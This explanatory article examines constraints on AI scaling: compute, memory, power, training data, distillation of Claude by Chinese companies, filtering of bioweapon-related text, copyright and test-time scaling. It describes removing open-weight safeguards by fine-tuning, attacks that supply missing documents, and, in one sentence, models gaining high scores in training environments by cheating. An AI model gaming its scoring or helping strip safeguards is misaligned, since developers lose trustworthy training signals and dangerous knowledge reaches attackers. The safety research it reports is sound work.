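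Memory capacity can also limit growth. A Rubin chip has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, so storing a two-terabyte model takes at least seven chips. Processing text takes more memory, and training takes more still because the calculated adjustments to the parameters must also be stored. An operator without enough HBM has to use a smaller model, store the parameters with fewer digits or use slower memory, however much arithmetic its chips can do.

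### Electricity, building time and money

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need roughly 6 gigawatts of power. The estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts of capacity. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips by then to be four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that saving, and the run to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves an increase of about 200-fold.

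The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, so the country could spare 6 gigawatts. Delivering that much to one place by a given date is harder. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build. Buying power directly from an existing plant avoids some of the cost and delay of a grid connection, but other grid users may object. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania site, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs.

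Developers can get around a local power shortage by spreading a training run over several sites, or by ordering new gas or solar generation three to five years ahead. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Electricity therefore limits how fast computing power can grow nationally, though it may cap the total at a single site.

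The largest sites have still grown quickly. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, reached about 700,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and a capital cost of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, to reach 1.1 million in July. Epoch AI's schedule then shows no new record until October 2027, when a Google site is due to reach 2 million. A Meta site is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, compared with about 5 million if the record had kept doubling every seven months. The schedule may miss undiscovered projects, but construction also tends to run late.

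Rising investment has paid for much of the growth so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4. According to a June 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to borrow, sell shares or use savings, so further growth depends more on what investors think of AI.

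More spending also doesn't buy proportionally more compute when parts are scarce. The brokerage KB Securities puts hyperscalers' AI infrastructure plans for 2027 at $1.3 trillion, 60% more than in 2026, according to Kim (2026) in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. The brokerage expects memory to take 57% of AI infrastructure spending in 2027, up from 40% in 2026 and 14% in 2025. If these forecasts describe the same spending, spending on everything except memory will grow by only about 15%. KB Securities recommended memory companies' shares in the same note, so its forecast deserves some caution.

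### How many processors can work on one training run?

A developer with enough chips, memory and power still can't shorten a training run indefinitely by adding chips, because parts of the work have to happen in order. The training program adjusts the parameters after each batch of text, and the next batch has to start from the adjusted values. Within a batch, every token passes through the network one layer at a time.

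Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month run can become under these conditions. Developers can split the work by giving different chips different tokens, parts of a layer, whole layers or experts. Each split makes the pieces smaller, and smaller pieces require more data movement for the same amount of arithmetic. In the matrix example, halving n divides the arithmetic by eight but the number of bytes moved by only four. The chips must also exchange partial results over a network slower than their own memory.

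Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that training runs on H100s start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which they define as the point where the chips work at less than 80% of the rate that a single chip can sustain. Larger runs remain possible, but each extra chip adds less. The threshold for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Nvidia roughly tripled arithmetic speed between the two generations but only doubled network bandwidth, so H100s spend more of their time waiting for data.

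Latency, the minimum delay before an operation finishes, sets a firmer limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication between chips. Their estimate of the largest possible run then follows in a few steps:

1. A network with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 multiplications in sequence for each batch, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
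2. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion batches.
3. At 4 million tokens per batch, the run can process almost 9 quadrillion tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with about 430 trillion parameters.
5. By the rule C = 6ND, the run takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Extra chips would not help beyond this point. The limit is sensitive to the assumptions, since cutting the delay tenfold would raise it a hundredfold. It applies to a single run of a given length, so a company with more chips could still carry out several runs at once or serve more customers.

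Larger batches would raise the ceiling too, because the run would need fewer adjustments. But they help only up to a point. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the parameters, and more tokens make the estimate more exact. McCandlish and colleagues proposed this approximation in 2018:

improvement per adjustment = maximum / (1 + s/b)

Here b is the number of tokens in the batch and s measures the noise. When b is much smaller than s, doubling the batch nearly doubles the improvement from each adjustment, so twice as many chips can finish the run in about half the time. When b equals s, which is called the critical batch size, each adjustment gives half the maximum improvement, and doubling the batch raises this only to two-thirds. Well beyond the critical batch size, adding more chips hardly shortens the run.

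The critical batch size grows as models improve, but researchers disagree about how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows as C^(1/6), so ten times the compute allows a batch about 1.5 times larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported C^0.33, which would allow a batch about 2.1 times larger. Using DeepSeek's figure raises the point where efficiency drops from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that figure rather optimistic.

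Later evidence falls in between. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that the critical batch size rises with the length of training but, past a certain point, not with the width of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from this line of research in which the critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. If developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, tokens grow as the square root of compute (C), so the critical batch size grows roughly as C^0.24. The experiments behind such rules are far smaller than the runs in question.

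Better hardware would also help, but mainly if bandwidth and latency improve together. Cutting latency tenfold moves the 80% point to 10^29 FLOP, connecting every H100 at the speed Nvidia provides within a group of eight moves it to 4 × 10^29, and doing both moves it to 5 × 10^31. Nvidia's newer systems already connect 72 chips at high speed, so the H100 estimate may be too low for them, although their faster arithmetic pushes the limit down. Cost may well stop developers first, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

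### What does ten times the compute buy?

If a developer balances parameters and tokens optimally, the loss above E in the Chinchilla formula falls with compute C as C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the corrected constants the exponent is about −0.18, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph round to −1/6. Ten times the compute therefore cuts this part of the loss by 32% to 34%, and halving it takes around 50 to 60 times.

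The table applies the corrected formula at 20 tokens per parameter. All the rows are extrapolations from much smaller models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.094 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 0.062 | 1.88 |
| 10^27 | 0.041 | 1.86 |
| 10^28 | 0.027 | 1.85 |
| 10^29 | 0.018 | 1.84 |

Increasing compute tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, lowers the total loss by only about 1%, but differences of this size can matter a lot. By the same formula, Chinchilla's total loss was also about 1% below Gopher's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

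One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens. Many tokens are easy for any decent model, and others are unpredictable for every model. A better grasp of chemistry improves predictions on only a small fraction of the text, so it barely changes the average, but it may decide most of the answers in a chemistry exam.

Long tasks magnify small differences further. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. Real tasks are less strict, since a model can often notice and correct its mistakes.

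Nobody has a reliable formula for predicting useful ability from loss. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that steady exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, ten times the compute adds roughly 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Developers therefore have to keep multiplying their compute to get steady gains from scaling, though these diminishing returns don't impose a ceiling.

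### Will growth slow after 2027?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

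It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, limited first by power and then by chips. In April 2025 it again expected power to be the main obstacle and estimated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

The projection has held up reasonably well so far. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase, or threefold growth a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, which is slower than the trend. If nobody has trained anything larger since, the required rate from late 2026 is more than fourfold a year. Companies often don't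 disclose their compute, so larger runs may exist.

The hardware for a larger training run probably exists already. A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of its 16-bit speed for 100 days, could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times as much as was used to train Grok 4. But companies also want these chips for experiments and inference. Epoch AI has estimated that training, experiments and inference each account for roughly a third of AI's power use.

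*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress that took about six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25. Genewein and colleagues' growth rates show how this could happen. If investment stopped growing, compute would rise only through better hardware, by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the fourfold increase that developers have been getting each year would take 3.4 years.

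Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues instead that investment, chips, energy and data can all keep growing on trend until 2030. It names a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, supply bottlenecks and a major change in how developers build AI as the most credible reasons growth might depart from that trend. Strong demand supports this view. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, well ahead of supply, and shortages attract money for expansion. Инк (2026), a Russian business publication, reports that SK Hynix will spend at least $30 billion on new capacity in 2026, up from about $23 billion in 2025. It also reports that the company's shares were almost 50% below their mid-year peak, as investors worried about construction delays and whether AI spending would pay off.

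The 2026 figures suggest that growth will slow but not stop. Investment can ease most of the physical constraints, but much of the memory and power capacity that companies order now will not arrive until around 2030. If spending rises 60% in 2027 and hardware improves by the usual 1.5 times, companies would add about 2.4 times as much new compute as in 2026, and higher memory prices would lower that figure. This is close to the current 2.5-fold growth in chip sales and well below fourfold growth.

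The largest training runs can grow faster than chip production for a while if their developers take a bigger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would use all of it by about 2028.

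## Is training data a limit, and can it be controlled?

A larger training run needs more text as well as more chips. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times as many tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites figures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which suggest that web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. The paper calls compute "effectively unbounded" and data "the true limiting factor". The shortages of memory and power make the claim about compute doubtful, but text could still run out before chips do.

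### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much text is on the indexed web. Google's index contains roughly 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, those pages hold a little over 400 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

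They then assumed that developers could train on 10% to 40% of web text without losing much performance, because much of it is too poor to be useful. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which they assumed has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. By the rule C = 6ND, a balanced run that used all of it would train a model with 20 trillion parameters and take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as xAI used for Grok 4.

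Training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest known ones in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. If that trend continues, the median estimate is that a single training run would use the whole stock of text in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out about a year sooner.

An earlier version of the forecast has already failed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites it as predicting that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revised forecast also counts ordinary web pages, because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than hand-picked sources. The amount of usable text therefore depends partly on how well developers can filter it.

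Villalobos and colleagues also estimated larger stocks, converting pictures and video into an equivalent number of text tokens:

| Source | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 |
| Web pages in search indexes | 510 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and messages | 3,100 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

When demand for data grows exponentially, finding more of it delays a shortage only briefly. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger would last only 2.6 years longer. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding private posts and messages would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and they warn that using this material would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying people to write isn't practical either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

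### Has the shortage slowed frontier models?

No public evidence shows that a shortage of training data has limited AI growth so far. A balanced training run, with 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 41 trillion tokens at Grok 4's compute, a tenth of the effective stock. It would need about 115 trillion at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the most the largest data centre could now support. This evidence is indirect, because leading companies rarely disclose the size of their datasets and many train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Still, the largest known runs are well short of the limit, and capability has kept rising.

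Some kinds of text are already scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medical text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one public web collection leaves only around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with just 5 million parameters.

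### Repeating text

Developers used to train on each document once. To find out what repetition is worth, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them on the same text hundreds of times. They replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

D' = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−R/r))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D' is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant r measures how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the experiments put it at about 15. The formula gives these values:

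| Passes through the text | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U |
| 4 | 4U | 3.7U |
| 16 | 16U | 10.5U |
| 40 | 40U | 14.9U |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 16U |

Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. Beyond about 16 passes, the benefit of repetition disappears quickly, and some models trained on the text 44 times got worse during training. Adding computer code to the text roughly doubled the effective number of tokens, even on tests that involved no code.

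Later work has tried to raise this limit by using more compute on the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. In experiments on 200 million tokens, the best combination needed about a fifth as much data as the standard recipe. Distilling an ensemble into one smaller model kept most of the gain. These experiments used less than 0.001% of the text in a frontier run, so the saving at that scale is uncertain and may even be larger. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis which finds that larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times, but the analysis covers linear regression, a far simpler method than a neural network.

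If a fivefold saving held for large models, it would postpone the shortage by a little under two years. The saving requires extra compute, so developers who run short of text will need even more chips.

### Synthetic text and practice tasks

A model can also write its own training text. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Models can therefore produce enough text, but Villalobos and colleagues describe the evidence on its quality as mixed. When models are trained repeatedly on model-written text, their output can steadily lose the variety found in human writing. Mixing in human text reduces the damage.

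Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over a thousand models to measure the effect of mixing synthetic text with ordinary web pages. When a third of the text was web pages that another model had rephrased, training reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with ordinary web pages alone, at the larger data budgets. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary web pages, and training only on model-written textbooks was worse. These results suggest that synthetic text can make the supply of human text last considerably longer but doesn't replace it.

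The limits on training data are different when a computer can check the answers, as it can for code and mathematical proofs. Developers increasingly use such checks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The task, the tools and the scoring program together make up an environment. For example, an environment might contain faulty software, a command line and tests that pass only when the model has fixed the fault.

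Environments limit growth differently from text. A model can practise in one many times, but skilled people usually have to design the tasks and make sure that the model can't get a high score by cheating. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Money and engineering time therefore limit the supply of environments, and compute limits how much a model can practise in them, since every attempt means running the model. Environments are also hard to build for work without a clear right answer, such as judging a legal strategy.

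### Learning from another company's model

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a company use a competitor's model as a source of data. Companies routinely distil their own models, but in 2026 American laboratories complained that Chinese companies were distilling American models on a very large scale, in breach of the laboratories' terms of use.

OpenAI raised the matter in a letter to a committee of the US Congress on 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported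 a further accusation. The numbers had grown again by September, when the company published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these figures from Anthropic's findings:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
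| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba's operators allegedly added an instruction to every request telling Claude to write out its reasoning before it answered, then used that reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, so they unknowingly supplied the prompts.

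If each exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges contain about 0.3 trillion tokens, under 2% of the text in a balanced training run of 10^26 FLOP. The exchanges are valuable because they contain high-quality worked answers that are expensive to produce any other way. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much those companies gained from them. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely.

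Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its account needs some independent support. A joint advisory by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. China has publicly rejected the American claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article cites a report that an American company has also used the practice, with Thinking Machines using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training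 data.

A company can monitor its own servers, so distillation is easier to notice than the copying of public web pages. Anthropic used internet addresses, request records and patterns of use unlike those of ordinary customers to identify the distillation campaigns it announced in February. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to share such evidence with each other and to subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, but an honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers.

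Blocking distillation is harder. The advisory describes a grey market of intermediaries that resell access and hide users' identities, with software that switches to another route when a company blocks one. Tom's Hardware points out that buyers can also obtain logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, so they never deal with the model's owner. A company could stop distillation by keeping a model entirely to itself, but then it couldn't sell access to the model.

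### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text

Developers can also control data by leaving some of it out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data keeps a model from acquiring that knowledge. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers can't monitor what users do, and users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further).

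The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and used a two-stage filter. A program first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. A small language model could then classify the flagged documents as ones to keep or drop. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

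They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the team removed questions that a model could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

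Filtering also protected against fine-tuning more than ten times better than earlier methods. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance even after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. This was still a small attack, which took 17 hours on two processors and used about a two-thousandth as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that attackers may find good text harder to get than compute, since the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

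Filtering failed when the models could look things up. A filtered model answered well when the team gave it a relevant scientific abstract. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this even without filtering. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text from training data, and their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to obey harmful requests can emerge without specific documents that teach it. The models in their study were also small, and the multiple-choice questions tested recall rather than the ability to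 plan an experiment. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, but the study couldn't test this.

### Restricting sensitive biological data

A filter works only if the developer chooses to use it, and the text it removes from the training data is still on the internet. Restricting data at its source would affect every developer. Biology is the most promising field for this because some of the most useful measurements, such as how particular mutations change a virus's ability to infect human cells, come from a fairly small number of specialised laboratories.

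In February 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay completely open. To use the most dangerous kinds, scientists would have to show a legitimate purpose and work inside a secure computer system. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for companies that keep their models on their own servers. A company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then give it access to a restricted library for trusted users.

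Tiered access can do little about genomes already in public databases. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA. Other researchers then fine-tuned the published model on public sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and restored part of the model's missing ability. Tiered access is more likely to work for measurements that laboratories have not yet made, provided that they restrict access before publication.

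### Copyright and disclosure rules

Copyright law affects training data more directly than any other law, but it was not designed to limit AI capabilities. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any models.

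The judge also accepted Anthropic's other method, which was to buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. Under the ruling, developers had to pay for books, but any developer that could pay could still train on them. Two days later another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but he attributed the result to the plaintiffs' weak arguments and suggested that training on books without permission would often be illegal. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. If more courts take this view, publishers could refuse to license their work, and law-abiding developers would have to do without it.

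Website owners have also begun to refuse the use of their text for AI training. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that in a single year, owners closed off about 5% of the text in a widely used web collection, and 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources. Most of these refusals are instructions to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, and a developer can ignore them. Copies collected in earlier years also remain in circulation.

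Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template asks for the main public datasets, the websites that supplied the most text, and the names of any AI models that generated synthetic data. This could help a copyright owner decide whether to sue, but it is much less useful for tracking the growth of AI, because developers give the amount of text only in broad bands. The highest band starts at 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could go from 15 trillion to 150 trillion without changing its answer.

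### Which data are bounded, observable or excludable?

The answer depends on who holds the data and whether anyone has already published them.

| Kind of data | Bounded? | Observable? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Yes, though repetition stretches it | The stock is, its use mostly isn't | Hardly |
| Private messages and company records | Yes | Mostly to the holder | Yes, by the holder |
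| New biological measurements | By laboratory capacity | Partly, through funders and journals | Yes, until publication |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | By money, skill and compute | No | Only by secrecy |
| Outputs of a competitor's model | By the access its owner sells | Partly, to the owner | Partly |
| Synthetic data from a developer's own model | Only by compute | No | No |

Public text is nearly the opposite of chips, because its supply has a rough ceiling but nobody can withhold it. Synthetic data that a developer generates with its own model has none of the three properties in itself. But generating and checking it takes computing power, so a government could limit it only by limiting computing power.

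## What does running a model longer or in many copies add?

The limits on chips, power and text apply mainly to training. Developers and users can get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each question. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or several copies can work at once while a program combines their results or chooses among them. Both methods count as scaling because they add operations without changing the model's parameters.

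### Longer reasoning

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before producing the next token. It can do more steps by writing down intermediate results, then reading them back and continuing from there. Reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024, learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

A model's reasoning steps have to happen in order, so adding chips does little to speed them up. At 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 48 minutes. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that for some problems no amount of parallel work can replace doing the steps in order. For example, a computer may have to calculate every intermediate state to predict a later state of certain physical systems. The paper draws on complexity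 theory, where most researchers believe that such problems exist but nobody has proved it.

Longer reasoning brings diminishing returns. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares benchmark scores with the number of tokens that models used. In every half-year period, extra tokens helped less as the total rose, and in most periods the run with the most tokens did not get the highest score. Newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off. The comparison covers many different models, so part of the levelling-off may come from weaker models that write at length.

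### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is over 99%. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Coverage often followed this formula:

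coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants that depend on the model and task. This formula fit the data less exactly than the scaling laws for training do, and more attempts did not help when a model lacked an ability altogether. One family of small models solved none of the problems in a programming contest even with 10,000 attempts.

Coverage only helps a user who can tell which attempt is right. A computer can often check code and formal proofs. When no automatic check exists, a common method is majority voting, which picks the most common answer. This works when errors are scattered across different answers, but if 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. Another method uses a reward model, a second network trained to score answers.

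Brown and colleagues compared voting and reward models with perfect checking on mathematical word problems. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from voting or reward models rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model was producing correct answers that neither method could reliably identify.

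The checker has to be very accurate when right answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would accept 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so an accepted answer picked at random would be right only about 9% of the time. The SWE-bench result relied on tests that already existed for each bug, and a programmer with a new bug may not have any.

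When answers can be checked reliably, running a weaker model several times can also cost less than running a better model once. In 2024, five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite problems for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Several agents can divide a task and exchange messages, so they can help or hinder each other in more ways than separate attempts can.

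*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. The others had a coordinator, direct discussion between agents, or both. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent.

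| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suited teams because agents could examine company filings, news and other sources at the same time. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although the recipe took a single search and every agent could already see the inventory.

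Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, so these results show whether dividing a fixed budget helps. A team with extra compute might do better. The results for software repair and command-line tasks are less certain because each of those tests used only 20 problems.

Checking also mattered for teams of agents. When agents worked separately, their mistakes went straight into the final answer, but in teams with a coordinator, the coordinator caught some of them. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in scores.

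Larger teams can also do worse than smaller ones. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every agent in a team ran on the same model. When that model had 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding agents lowered the team's scores. With models of about 70 billion parameters, scores rose up to a certain team size, then fell sharply on reasoning tasks but less on knowledge questions.

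### How much faster can a team finish?

Suppose s copies of a model can share out a fraction p of a task, and the rest has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a rule from the 1960s about parallel computers, gives the largest possible speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a task takes one copy of a model 100 hours and 95% of the work can be split among copies, the other 5 hours remain however many copies are added. With 19 copies, the task would take 10 hours, a speed-up of 10. With 1,000 copies, the shared part would take about six minutes and the whole task about 5.1 hours, a speed-up of only about 20.

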